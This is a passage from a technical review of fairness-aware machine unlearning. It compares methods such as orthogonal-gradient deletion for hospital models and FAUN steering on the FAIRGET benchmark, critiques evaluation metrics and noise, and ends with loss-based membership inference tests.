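Oesterling and colleagues tested their update on COMPAS, Adult and HSLS, a survey of high-school students and their parents. They deleted up to 10% of each dataset from the racial minority, or up to 20% from the majority. They measured fairness as the average of the racial gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, and reported it only in graphs.

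When minority records were deleted from COMPAS and HSLS, the update matched fair retraining almost perfectly and had a much smaller gap than models trained without the penalty. When majority records were deleted, it had the smallest gap of the methods compared on all three datasets. Minority deletions were harder on Adult, because the minority makes up only about 10% of the records and the largest deletion removes nearly all of it. Models without the penalty became fairer as more of the minority was deleted. The penalised models still had a smaller gap, but it varied widely over the five runs because the penalty depends on averages, which are unreliable when so few minority records remain.

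The penalty cost little accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in percent after the largest deletions.

| Deletion | Method | COMPAS | Adult | HSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, 10% of data | Ordinary retraining | 65.2 | 82.2 | 73.0 |
| | Fair retraining | 66.1 | 81.6 | 71.3 |
| | Fair update | 66.1 | 81.6 | 72.1 |
| Majority, 20% of data | Ordinary retraining | 65.2 | 81.4 | 73.6 |
| | Fair retraining | 65.3 | 81.3 | 72.5 |
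| | Fair update | 65.3 | 81.4 | 72.5 |

The 71.3 for HSLS may be a copying error, because it also appears in the results for random deletion. Equal error rates did not always mean equal accuracy. The difference in accuracy between the races was less consistent, and was sometimes larger with the penalty than without it.

Like those of Zhang and colleagues, these experiments select records for deletion by the attribute alone, so they don't cover the more damaging case in which most of the deleted records also share a label. The time saved is also modest in absolute terms, since after a 5% deletion from Adult, the update took 9 seconds and retraining took 37.

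### Separating forgetting from fairness in hospital models

Neural networks have no single optimum to jump to, so fairness-aware deletion has to proceed in many small steps. Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, a study in *Nature Communications*, developed such a method for hospital models. (This is not the team behind Fast Model Debiasing.) It uses three losses:

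- $L_r$, the ordinary prediction loss on retained patients.
- $L_f$, minus the prediction loss on deleted patients, so that lowering it makes those predictions worse.
- $L_e$, an equality loss on retained patients. For each label and each pair of ethnic groups, it averages the squared difference between the predicted probabilities of a patient from one group and a patient from the other.

Lowering one of these losses can raise another. The method therefore removes from the forgetting gradient everything that would affect the other two. With $g_r$, $g_f$ and $g_e$ as the three gradients, each step goes as follows:

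1. Scale $g_r$ to length one and call it $v_1$.
2. Subtract from $g_e$ its part along $v_1$, scale the rest to length one and call it $v_2$.
3. Subtract from $g_f$ its parts along $v_1$ and $v_2$:
$$g_f^{\perp}=g_f-(g_f\cdot v_1)\,v_1-(g_f\cdot v_2)\,v_2.$$
4. Move the weights against $\alpha g_f^{\perp}+\beta g_r+\gamma g_e$, where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each aim.

Suppose a network has three weights, with $g_r=(1,0,0)$, $g_e=(0,1,0)$ and $g_f=(-3,1,2)$. Following $g_f$ directly would damage predictions for retained patients, because its first entry has the opposite sign from that of $g_r$. The projection leaves $(0,0,2)$, which changes only the third weight. A small enough step in this direction affects neither $L_r$ nor $L_e$.

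Chen and colleagues describe all three gradients as mutually orthogonal, but their formulas project only the forgetting gradient, so the steps along $g_r$ and $g_e$ can still bring back what the forgetting step removed and can conflict with each other. The orthogonality is also approximate in practice. It applies to the current batch of patients, and the Adam optimiser, which the study used throughout, rescales each weight's update separately, so the final step is generally no longer orthogonal.

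The equality loss squares each difference before averaging, so gaps for different labels can't cancel, whereas they can in a linear model with the penalty $F$. But it also penalises differences among patients of the same ethnicity, because the average squared difference between two groups equals the squared difference of their means plus the variance within each group.

### Results by ethnicity and hospital

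The main dataset, CURIAL, contains records from emergency departments in four British hospital trusts. A small network predicts COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. The researchers trained it only on Oxford patients, 855 with the disease and 85,607 from before the pandemic, and tested it on other patients from all four trusts. A second version pools all 215,652 patients and compares hospitals instead of ethnic groups. For two American intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, recurrent networks predict death in hospital. For eICU, they also predict shock within four hours.

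The table shows results after deleting 10% of the training records. The first number in each cell is the standard deviation of the true positive rate across groups, in percentage points, so lower is fairer. The second is the AUROC in percent, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

| Test data | Original | Retrained | SCRUB | Orthogonal method |
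|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 6.0 / 88.0 | 5.4 / 87.5 | 7.0 / 79.9 | 4.6 / 86.2 |
| Portsmouth | 8.7 / 85.6 | 11.2 / 85.5 | 13.1 / 78.1 | 5.5 / 83.0 |
| Birmingham | 9.2 / 88.5 | 9.5 / 88.3 | 11.1 / 78.5 | 8.7 / 86.5 |
| Bedfordshire | 14.8 / 89.0 | 12.9 / 89.4 | 15.4 / 79.0 | 10.2 / 86.3 |
| Pooled, by hospital | 1.3 / 90.7 | 2.6 / 90.5 | 2.2 / 83.7 | 0.7 / 85.5 |
| eICU, death | 4.1 / 85.3 | 4.3 / 84.7 | 7.5 / 78.4 | 3.6 / 81.1 |
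| eICU, shock | 7.0 / 86.2 | 7.4 / 85.6 | 8.9 / 77.3 | 4.8 / 80.1 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 4.3 / 87.0 | 4.3 / 85.6 | 5.8 / 80.5 | 3.2 / 82.4 |

The orthogonal method has a smaller gap than the original model in every row. Chen and colleagues deleted random patients, not patients from particular ethnic groups, so their results don't show how the methods handle skewed requests. Retraining without the same records barely changed the gap in most rows, with Portsmouth and the pooled data as the main exceptions. This changes the meaning of their main finding, that respecting some patients' right to be forgotten makes care less fair for others. The extra unfairness comes mostly from imprecise editing methods such as SCRUB, not from the loss of the patients' data.

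The comparison favours the new method because it is the only one in the table with a fairness objective. The hospital study needed to compare retraining with and without its equality loss, as Oesterling and colleagues did with their penalty. Its main tables also omit a version with the equality loss but without the projection. Histograms show that the projection removes the conflict between gradients, which it is designed to do, but they don't measure how much fairness it adds.

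Retraining lowered AUROC by at most 1.4 points, while the orthogonal method lowered it by 1.8 to 6.1 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a hospital should consider retraining after a fall of 5 to 10%. By that rule, the pooled model and the shock model would both need a review after a 10% deletion.

Some of the ethnic gaps are also based on very few patients. The Bedfordshire test set has 1,863 patients, of whom 210 had COVID-19. Only 76 patients were Black and 27 were of mixed ethnicity. At the average infection rate, about nine of the Black patients and three of the mixed-ethnicity patients would have had COVID-19, so one more correct diagnosis could raise the true positive rate by about 11 points in the first group or 33 in the second. The researchers repeated the training five times, but this does not reduce the uncertainty because the test patients stay the same.

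For hospitals, the study also reports the spread in how often the model predicts COVID-19 at each site, which fell from 5.8 to 4.6 points. The disease was much more common in the Portsmouth and Bedfordshire data (about 11%) than in the data from Oxford (2.6%) or Birmingham (0.8%). As with hair colour in CelebA, even a perfect classifier would therefore have a gap, in this case a spread of about five points.

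Deletion was least effective for small requests, which are the most realistic. After 1% of the Oxford data was deleted, an attack designed to recognise deleted patients scored 0.746, compared with 0.521 against a retrained model and 0.5 for guessing.

### FAIRGET: deleting invented people

Nobody knows what a perfectly fair model would predict on the hospital data. Orsingher and colleagues avoid this problem with FAIRGET, a benchmark of 4,000 fictitious people, with ten portraits of each person and about 225,000 questions and answers in total. They generated 450,000 faces, labelled them by age, sex and ethnicity with an automatic classifier, and selected a balanced set. They then used rules to assign each person a biography, including a name, a job, a home town and political views.

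Half of the people are used for training and deletion. Two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, learn these people's biographies from portraits and questions. The training answers never mention sex, age or ethnicity, but these attributes are visible in the portraits.

The other half of the faces test for fairness. The models have never seen these faces, so they can only guess each person's politics or wealth. The demographic parity gap should be zero. For example, a model should guess "right-wing" as often for men as for everyone else. Deleting half of the right-wing men makes the remaining men mostly left-wing, and a model can learn this new spurious correlation.

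### Steering the model during training

Orsingher and colleagues' own method, FAUN, builds on activation steering. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes a question. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to these activations. Researchers usually find the vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another, and add it whenever the model runs. Used that way, steering would hide a person's details without removing them from the model's weights.

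FAUN uses steering only during training. For each person $i$ in the forget set, it computes the vector from the average retained activation to that person's average activation at one layer, $u_i=\bar h_i-\bar h_r$. It then fine-tunes the model on retained questions as follows:

1. Take a question about a retained person and run the model up to the chosen layer.
2. Add $\alpha u_i$ to the activations, so that they resemble those for deleted person $i$.
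3. Let the model finish its answer, and train it to give the correct answer for the retained person.

Over many steps, the model learns to ignore the signals that identified person $i$. When later asked about that person, it should give someone else's details.

But if most deleted people are right-wing men, the vectors $u_i$ also contain what right-wing men have in common. The model then learns to give retained people's answers for male faces in general, and few retained people are now right-wing men. With steering alone, the parity gap was 23.3 points.

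### Removing the group's directions without labels

FAUN tries to remove this shared part without knowing anyone's group. If the requests come mainly from one group, the average activation of the forget set, $\bar h_f$, should differ from the training average $\bar h_{tr}$ mainly in the directions that encode that group. The method first applies principal component analysis to the training activations, which finds perpendicular directions $V$ along which they vary. It then measures how far the forget set's average lies along each one:

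$$p=V^\top(\bar h_f-\bar h_{tr}).$$

It keeps the $c$ directions with the smallest absolute values in $p$, written $V_c$, and discards the others as probable carriers of group information. The steering vector becomes

$$\tilde u_i=V_cV_c^\top(\bar h_i-\bar h_r).$$

With this change, the gap for right-wing men fell from 23.3 points to 0.2. A simpler version, which analyses only the forget set and discards the directions in which its members differ least, reduced it to 18.3 points. The published pseudocode selects the smallest values instead of the smallest absolute values, which may be only an error in the printed version. Principal components have arbitrary signs, so following the pseudocode as printed would keep some of the directions most closely tied to the group.

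The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after deleting half of one group. The first two columns show the percentage of questions about deleted and retained people that the model answers correctly. The average gap is the distance from the benchmark's ideal model, which forgets as a retrained model would and has no parity gap. Lower values are better.

| Group and method | Deleted people | Retained people | Parity gap | Average gap |
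|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right-wing men** | | | | |
| Original model | 74.9 | 67.2 | 4.25 | n/a |
| Plain retraining | 17.2 | 67.6 | 30.42 | n/a |
| MIU | 16.9 | 68.1 | 13.62 | 8.14 |
| False labels | 39.8 | 59.0 | 2.51 | 10.26 |
| FAUN | 34.8 | 57.6 | 0.18 | 8.72 |
| **Adults with low net worth** | | | | |
| Original model | 74.6 | 67.2 | 4.35 | n/a |
| Plain retraining | 17.1 | 66.3 | 17.65 | n/a |
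| MIU | 22.2 | 68.6 | 11.70 | 10.70 |
| False labels | 43.9 | 64.1 | 10.91 | 10.96 |
| FAUN | 42.0 | 63.8 | 7.10 | 9.71 |

For right-wing men, plain retraining increased the parity gap sevenfold, while FAUN almost eliminated it. But FAUN still correctly answered 34.8% of questions about deleted people, twice as many as the retrained model, which can only guess. Its accuracy on retained people also fell by nearly ten points. For adults with low net worth, FAUN forgot less, and its parity gap was larger than the original model's.

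A small parity gap can also be misleading. A method that teaches the model to answer "I don't know" had a gap of 0.04 in the second experiment, but the model then answered only 17% of questions about retained people. The difference between FAUN's 0.18 and the 2.51 for false labels may be due to chance, because a gap measured on about 1,000 men and 1,000 women has a standard error of roughly two points.

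MIU forgot better than FAUN in both experiments and kept more knowledge of retained people, but its parity gaps were larger. Its average gap was better than FAUN's for right-wing men and worse for adults with low net worth. The ranking for right-wing men is uncertain because another table in the paper swaps the original and retrained models between the two experiments, which assigns the rise from 4.25 to 30.42 to the deletion of adults with low net worth. With the references swapped, FAUN would lead for right-wing men by about 8.0 to 8.4 and keep its lead in the other experiment. In either case, retraining made the model much less fair.

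FAUN's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. When Idefics3-8B had to forget half of the tall women, FAUN raised the parity gap from 1.4 to 10.6 points, while SimNPO, a general method for language models, lowered it to 0.3. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to forget 90% of the single Asian people, FAUN held the gap at 4.8 points, compared with 29.6 for retraining, but MIU and SimNPO had better average gaps.

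### What each method must know about groups

| Method | Group information required |
|---|---|
| Oesterling and colleagues | Race and label of every record, for training and for deletion |
| Chen and colleagues | Ethnicity or hospital, and label, of retained patients |
| MIU | Label and attribute of every record |
| FAUN | None, but it must know which records belong to the same person |

The hospital method doesn't need the ethnicity of the patients whose data is deleted, which helps if they want that detail erased too. It does need good ethnicity records for the patients who remain. Ethnicity was unknown for 13% of Oxford's pre-pandemic patients and 23% of Portsmouth's, and the study treats "unknown" as a separate group. Because this group mixes patients of different ethnicities, equalising error rates between it and the others may do little for any actual ethnic group.

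Instead of using group labels, FAUN assumes that one group dominates the deletion requests. An organisation still needs group labels for at least some people to check this assumption or measure the parity gap afterwards.

### When the forget set's average is a poor guide

Orsingher and colleagues tested a mixed forget set in which 75% of the people were right-wing men and 25% came evenly from all groups. FAUN's parity gap was 8.2 points, compared with 20.2 for SimNPO. This variation is fairly easy for FAUN because the evenly chosen people have about the same average as the training set. They shorten the difference $\bar h_f-\bar h_{tr}$ by a quarter without changing its direction, so the ranking of the components stays the same, apart from noise.

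If the requests are balanced across all groups, the difference is close to zero and the ranking is mostly noise. FAUN then discards directions almost at random, but there is no new bias to prevent. On FIUBench, an older benchmark with balanced requests, it still had the best average gap of the five methods tested, although that comparison didn't measure fairness. Very small forget sets are also a problem, because the average of a few people reflects their individual features as much as their group, and discarding those directions could make these people harder to forget.

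The assumption fails most seriously when members of two opposite groups are deleted together. Suppose the training data contain 500 people in each combination of sex and politics, and 250 right-wing men and 250 left-wing women ask for deletion. The forget set is then half male and half right-wing, like the training set. If sex and politics affect the activations independently, the two sets have the same average activation, and FAUN has no group direction to remove. But after deletion, one third of the remaining men are right-wing, compared with two thirds of the remaining women. This 33-point gap is twice the gap left by deleting only the 250 right-wing men. No method that uses only the forget set's average could detect it, but counting each combination of sex and politics in a labelled sample of the retained data would.

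## Reading accuracy and fairness scores after deletion

Several scores that researchers use to compare unlearning methods are good even for an unedited model, and others improve when a model gets worse for everyone. To interpret a score correctly, readers need to know which records it covers and its value before the deletion.

### Four accuracies

For any set of records $S$, accuracy is the share that the model labels correctly:

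$$\text{Acc}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb 1[\hat y(x)=y].$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted label, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The four usual scores are this formula computed on different sets.

| Score | Records in $S$ | Helps to show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained-set accuracy (RA) | Training records that stay | Damage to what the model had learned | Accuracy on new records |
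| Forget-set accuracy (UA) | Deleted records | Whether the model still gets them right | Whether it remembers them or just knows the group |
| Test accuracy (TA) | New records from all groups | General usefulness | Harm to a small group |
| Deleted-group accuracy (GA) | New records from the group that lost data | Whether the model still works for that group | Whether the deleted records are gone |

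Papers use the abbreviation UA for two different quantities. De Min and colleagues use it for accuracy on the forget set. Fan and colleagues report one minus that accuracy, as does *OFMU* (2025), although it defines UA as accuracy. A UA of 30% can therefore mean that the model classifies 30% of the deleted records correctly or 30% incorrectly. Comparing the UA of the original and retrained models usually shows which is meant, because retraining normally lowers accuracy on the deleted records and raises the error.

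Lower forget-set accuracy isn't always better. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, made vision-language models forget 100 multiple-choice questions. Models retrained without those questions still answered 77% to 85% of them correctly, so an edited model that scored much lower had lost more accuracy than it should have. With one of these models, training on false answers gave the lowest forget-set accuracy of six methods at every learning rate. At the highest learning rate, it also left the model farthest from the retrained one, because accuracy on the retained questions had collapsed too. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports retained-set and test accuracy alongside forget-set accuracy to catch this general damage.

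An edited model can match the retrained model's forget-set accuracy and still behave differently. Two models that each get 14 of 28 deleted pictures right may be right about different pictures, so *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) recommends comparing the edited and retrained models record by record. The score also depends on the format of the test. In one experiment with science questions, Khan and colleagues reordered the answer options in deleted questions that edited models now got wrong. The edited models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the retrained model.

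### Comparing deleted records with unseen members of the group

Suppose that the deleted records are a random sample of their group and that the deletion has worked. The model should then treat them like other members of the group that it has never seen. The difference

$$\Delta=\text{Acc}(D_f)-\text{Acc}(\text{test records from the same group})$$

should be close to zero. Forget-set accuracy alone can fall for two reasons, because the model has lost what it memorised about those records or because it has become worse at recognising the whole group. Subtracting the group's test accuracy largely removes the second reason.

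These are the percentage-point differences when half of the group is deleted, calculated from the averages De Min and colleagues report. All edited models in the table use reweighting unless otherwise noted.

| Model | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 27.9 | 7.8 |
| Plain retraining | −3.1 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Reweighted retraining | −1.6 | 7.9 | −0.3 |
| L1-sparse | 2.5 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
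| SalUn | 1.8 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.5 | 22.4 | 3.2 |
| MIU without reweighting | 0.0 | −0.2 | 8.6 |
| MIU | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

On Waterbirds, reweighted MIU removes most of the original difference, as plain retraining does, while reweighted SCRUB keeps about four fifths of it. Reweighted retraining has a difference of 7.9 points even though it never used the deleted pictures. Those 7.9 points amount to about two pictures out of 28, so a difference of this size on Waterbirds doesn't indicate that deletion failed.

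MIU's results are less favourable on FairFace. Without reweighting, its difference is 8.6 points, slightly more than the original model's, so it may not have forgotten the deleted pictures. De Min and colleagues credit the calibration term for the high forget-set accuracy, but that term should help deleted and unseen members about equally, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard error is roughly three points, though that estimate comes from only three runs.

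The results at a deletion ratio of 0.1 strengthen this doubt. Reweighted MIU classifies 82.3% of the deleted FairFace pictures correctly, compared with 79.2% for the original model. Its difference is 11.1 points, compared with 7.6 for the original model and 0.9 for reweighted retraining. On this evidence, MIU forgot little or nothing in that experiment, and reweighting did not help as it had at 0.5.

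On CelebA, where the original difference is only 1.3 points, a method could pass by leaving the model unchanged. To guard against such cases, Khan and colleagues evaluate methods only when the original model's forget-set accuracy is at least 15 points above the retrained model's. They chose this threshold for forget sets of 100 questions, where the standard error of the difference is four or five points, and excluded a benchmark with a gap of 12.7 points. On CelebA, the gap between the original model and the model retrained with reweighting is 2.2 points.

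De Min and colleagues also argue that forget-set and deleted-group accuracy correlate strongly after unlearning, and that this indicates proper removal. A correlation can't establish that, because it doesn't measure the size of the difference between the two accuracies, which is what matters. If every method scored exactly 20 points higher on the deleted pictures than on new ones, the correlation would be perfect even though none of the methods had forgotten the pictures.

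The difference between accuracy on the deleted records and accuracy on test records from the same group has two weaknesses. It can be near zero even when the model has become useless for the group. MIU without its retaining term, for example, scores about 17% on both deleted and new waterbirds on land. The difference also depends on the deleted and test records being equally hard to classify. The retrained model provides a check on this, since it can't have memorised the deleted records. Its difference on CelebA is −3.1 points, which suggests that the deleted blond men were slightly harder to classify than those in the test set. Subtracting the retrained model's difference from the edited model's corrects for this, but adds the noise of a second model.

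### Equalised odds and demographic parity

Fairness scores compare people with different attribute values. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds, which requires the prediction $\hat Y$ to be independent of the attribute $A$ among people with the same true label $Y$. With two labels and two attribute values, De Min and colleagues measure the violation as

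$$\text{EO}=\frac12\sum_{y=0}^{1}\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=1)\big|.$$

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions whatever the true labels are, and the corresponding gap is

$$\text{DP}=\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)\big|.$$

Zero is the best value for both.

The equalised odds score averages two gaps that can be very different. The original CelebA model scores 24.2 points. Among blond people, the rate of "blond" predictions differs by 45.3 points between women and men, so among people who aren't blond it must differ by only about three. Only the first gap concerns blond men. Hardt and colleagues treat that gap as a separate criterion, equal opportunity, and it is more informative here than the average.

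Demographic parity is nearly useless for detecting the harm from this deletion. On CelebA, plain retraining lowered accuracy on blond men by about six points, but the parity gap rose only from 18.7 to 18.9 points. The equal-opportunity gap rose from 45.3 to 51.0 points. The parity gap changed so little because only about 2% of the men in the training data are blond. If six more blond men in every hundred get the wrong label, the share of all men labelled "blond" falls by roughly 0.1 points.

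Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another at the same rate. They observe that this arises naturally when there is little training data on one group, as happens after a skewed deletion. Second, as already discussed for CelebA, even a perfect classifier violates parity when the true labels are related to the attribute.

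A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, but Hardt and colleagues point out that a useless model that gives everyone the same answer does too. Such a model also satisfies demographic parity.

The FairFace results show a milder version of this problem. Retraining with group-DRO improved equalised odds from 5.4 points to 2.3, the best value of any retrained or edited model in the main comparison. But it also made the model less accurate overall and for the group that had lost its data. A fairness score should therefore be reported with each group's accuracy before and after the deletion.

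### The deleted group may not be the worst group

On CelebA and Waterbirds, the group that loses records also has the lowest accuracy, so deleted-group accuracy and worst-group accuracy are the same number. On FairFace, the two can move in opposite directions. Reweighted retraining nearly restored the deleted group's accuracy there, while worst-group accuracy fell from 9.4% to 6.1%.

Equalised odds doesn't reveal this decline either. It returns almost to its original value (5.6 points, compared with 5.4) because De Min and colleagues compute it on FairFace by comparing Black people with everyone else and ages 20–29 with all other ages. The classifier could lose all its accuracy on an elderly group without much effect on the score.

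The decline may be only noise, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually below every group's true accuracy. For example, if ten groups each had 25 test pictures and a true accuracy of 20%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 9% on average. The worst group can also change from run to run. The same reasoning applies to reweighted MIU's 16.3%, so neither figure is very informative without the name of the worst group, its number of test pictures and its accuracy in the original model.

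*meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing a model's performance on subgroups, lets users set a minimum group size and ignores any group below it. This makes the worst-group score more stable, but it leaves out the smallest groups, which deletion is most likely to harm. Anyone who uses such a cutoff should list the groups it excludes.

### The average gap and the score for doing nothing

The six scores behind the average gap that De Min and colleagues report are the four accuracies, equalised odds and a membership-inference score. Let $m_s$ be the value of score $m$ in run $s$, in percent. With three runs, the average gap is

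$$100-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{m}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\big|m_s(\text{edited})-m_s(\text{reference})\big|,$$

where the reference is the model from reweighted retraining.

The paper doesn't report an average gap for the original model, but its published averages allow an estimate. On Waterbirds at a ratio of 0.5, the original model differs from the reference by 25.0 points in forget-set accuracy, 20.3 in the membership score, 5.0 in deleted-group accuracy and 2.7 in the other three scores combined. The total is 53.0, or an average of 8.8 across the six scores. Subtracting that from 100 gives the original model an average gap of 91.2. The table gives the result of this calculation for the original model, followed by the figure for reweighted MIU.

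| Dataset | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 99.8, 99.7 | 99.2, 99.2 | 96.4, 99.2 |
| Waterbirds | 93.0, 93.5 | 91.2, 97.5 | 88.0, 97.9 |
| FairFace | 98.3, 97.6 | 97.7, 99.0 | 92.0, 95.0 |

On CelebA at 0.5, the untouched model ties with the best method in the comparison. At 0.1, it does about as well as MIU on CelebA and Waterbirds and better on FairFace. MIU clearly beats the untouched model on Waterbirds at 0.5 and on all three datasets at 0.9. MIU also beats it on FairFace at 0.5, but by a smaller margin than a reader might infer from the score of 99.0.

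The original model scores high because the reference is reweighted retraining, which is meant to preserve the original model's behaviour. The two therefore match on most of the six scores. Only forget-set accuracy and the membership score are supposed to change, and on CelebA they hardly do. The same calculation gives plain retraining 96.8 on CelebA and 95.6 on FairFace at 0.5, so on both datasets the original model, which has forgotten nothing, ranks above a model that never used the deleted records.

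These estimates are slightly too high because they compare averages over three runs, whereas De Min and colleagues say they take the differences within each run and then average them. Their printed formula puts the averaging inside the absolute value, but the published numbers match their description. Reweighted MIU's published scores at 0.5 are therefore 99.0, 96.9 and 98.7, compared with estimates of 99.2, 97.5 and 99.0.

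The correction can be much larger for an unstable method. On CelebA, reweighted SalUn's average forget-set accuracy is 3.2 points from the reference, but the average distance within runs is 8.2, because averaging the accuracies first lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Using the per-run distances lowers its score from 99.1 to the published 96.1. The untouched model would probably lose a few tenths of a point too, so its tie with MIU on CelebA is approximate.

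The average gap in FAIRGET, where lower is better, has the same problem. A model that nobody edited, one that forgot little and one that lost most of its knowledge can all get nearly the same score. When Orsingher and colleagues deleted half of the right-wing men, the unedited model would have scored about 16.1, and two of the methods they tested score 16.2. One teaches the model to answer "I don't know", but the model still answers 61.5% of the questions about deleted people correctly. The other, LUNAR, reduces this to 19.8% but also lowers accuracy on retained people from 67.2% to 16.7%.

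Khan and colleagues used the original model as a baseline. They first excluded edited models whose accuracy on retained questions had dropped below 70%. Of the 170 that remained, 132 were closer than the original to the retrained model's accuracy on the forget and retained sets. The other 38 were further from it than the original was.

A simple way to make the average gap easier to interpret is to report what share of the original distance a method removes. If $d$ is the average distance from the reference, this share is

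$$1-\frac{d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{original}}}.$$

With the averages above, reweighted MIU removes 72% of the distance on Waterbirds at 0.5, 56% on FairFace and none on CelebA. This percentage is unstable when the original distance is very small, but such an experiment provides little evidence about forgetting anyway.

### How noisy the scores are

On Waterbirds at a ratio of 0.1, the forget set has five pictures, so each one changes forget-set accuracy by 20 points, compared with 3.6 at a ratio of 0.5. Over three runs at 0.1, the original model made 11 correct predictions out of 15 and the plainly retrained model made 7, so the entire measured effect of retraining on forget-set accuracy comes from a difference of four predictions. De Min and colleagues acknowledge that forget-set accuracy fluctuates strongly in this setting.

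A confidence interval makes this uncertainty visible. For $n$ records and a measured accuracy $\hat p$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. If a model gets 15 of 28 deleted pictures right, the interval runs from 36% to 70%. For three out of five, it runs from 23% to 88%. An interval of about five points either way around an accuracy of 50% takes roughly 384 records.

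*meval* uses this interval for accuracy. The interval works better than the usual normal approximation when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. The bootstrap, another common approach, repeatedly resamples the test records and recalculates the score, but according to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), it is unreliable for extremely small samples. For example, if all five records are classified correctly, every resample also has perfect accuracy and the interval has no width.

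Training adds a second source of noise. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the variation between original models from the variation between edits of the same original. If researchers train $I$ original models and edit each one $J$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac1I\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

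Many studies train one model and edit it several times. Increasing $J$ then shrinks only the second term, so even after a thousand edits we don't know how the method would do on another original model. In tests with 75 separately trained networks, Lanyon and colleagues found that the first term was often larger. For one method, UNSIR, they estimate that an average of about 184 original models would be needed to measure forget-set accuracy to within ±1 point.

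De Min and colleagues seem to avoid the main error, since their original model's scores also vary between runs, but three is still a small number of runs. More runs would reduce the noise from training, but they wouldn't reduce the noise from having only 28 deleted pictures unless each run deleted a different sample.

Small forget sets can combine both sources of noise. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, deleted a random 0.1% of a set of celebrity photographs, or about 18 pictures, and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. For two combinations of method and network, the difference in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models had standard deviations of 34 and 38 points. Simple fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 had an average difference of only 2.8 points but a standard deviation of 24, so many individual runs must have been far from the retrained model's accuracy,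 some above it and some below.

Scores vary less from one forget set to another when the sets are larger. *RULER* (2026) repeated its tests with five different forget sets on each of ten datasets. One score's typical standard deviation between forget sets was as high as 0.112 when the sets had at most 12 records, but no higher than 0.015 when they had 1,000 or more.

### What to report

Besides the group counts recorded before the deletion, a useful report should contain at least the following:

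- The number of test records in each group, with a confidence interval for every accuracy based on a small group.
- Test accuracy for every group before and after the deletion, including the worst group by name.
- Forget-set accuracy, deleted-group accuracy and the difference between them, for the original, edited and retrained models.
- The gaps in true positive and false positive rates as separate numbers, with the accuracies behind them.
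- The untouched original model as a row in every comparison, and the individual scores behind any average.
- The results of each run, from several separately trained original models.

An organisation that lacks the resources to retrain has no reference model, but it can still report scores for the original and edited models. The main accuracy-based evidence of forgetting is then the difference in accuracy between deleted and unseen members of the group. This evidence is strong only if the difference was large in the original model.

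Some groups will be too small for any of these numbers to show whether deletion harmed them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in a subgroup, and its test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends reporting the smallest gap the data could have revealed, and treating a subgroup without a significant gap as unresolved rather than safe. For a group of five, an organisation would have to collect more test records, combine the group with similar ones, or look for evidence of harm in how the model makes its decisions.

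## Testing whether deleted records can still be recognised as training data

Accuracy measures only whether labels are correct, so it misses smaller traces of training. A model may label two pictures correctly but give the right label a probability of 99% for the one it trained on and 80% for the other. Membership inference uses such differences to predict whether a record was in the training data. If it identifies deleted records as training data for an edited model but not for one retrained without them, the edit did not fully remove their influence.

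### Guessing from the loss

Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so training records (members) tend to have a lower loss than new ones. In the example above, the losses are 0.01 and 0.22 respectively. The simplest attack sets a threshold, say 0.1, and classifies every record with a loss below it as a member.

De Min and colleagues use a version of this attack. They train a small classifier to tell the losses of retained records from those of validation records, which the model has never seen. They then apply it to the forget set and report

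$$\text{MIA}=\frac{\text{forget-set records judged to be non-members}}{|D_f|}.$$

A perfect attack would score 0% on the original model, which was trained on all of these records, and 100% on a retrained model, which was trained on none of them. The difference between the two scores shows how powerful the attack is. The last column below gives the share of the attack's guesses that are correct across both models; random guessing would give 50%. The deletion ratio is 0.5.

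| Dataset | Original model | Plain retraining | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.9% | 1.6% | 50% |
| FairFace | 0.2% | 0.9% | 50% |
| Waterbirds | 33.3% | 54.8% | 61% |

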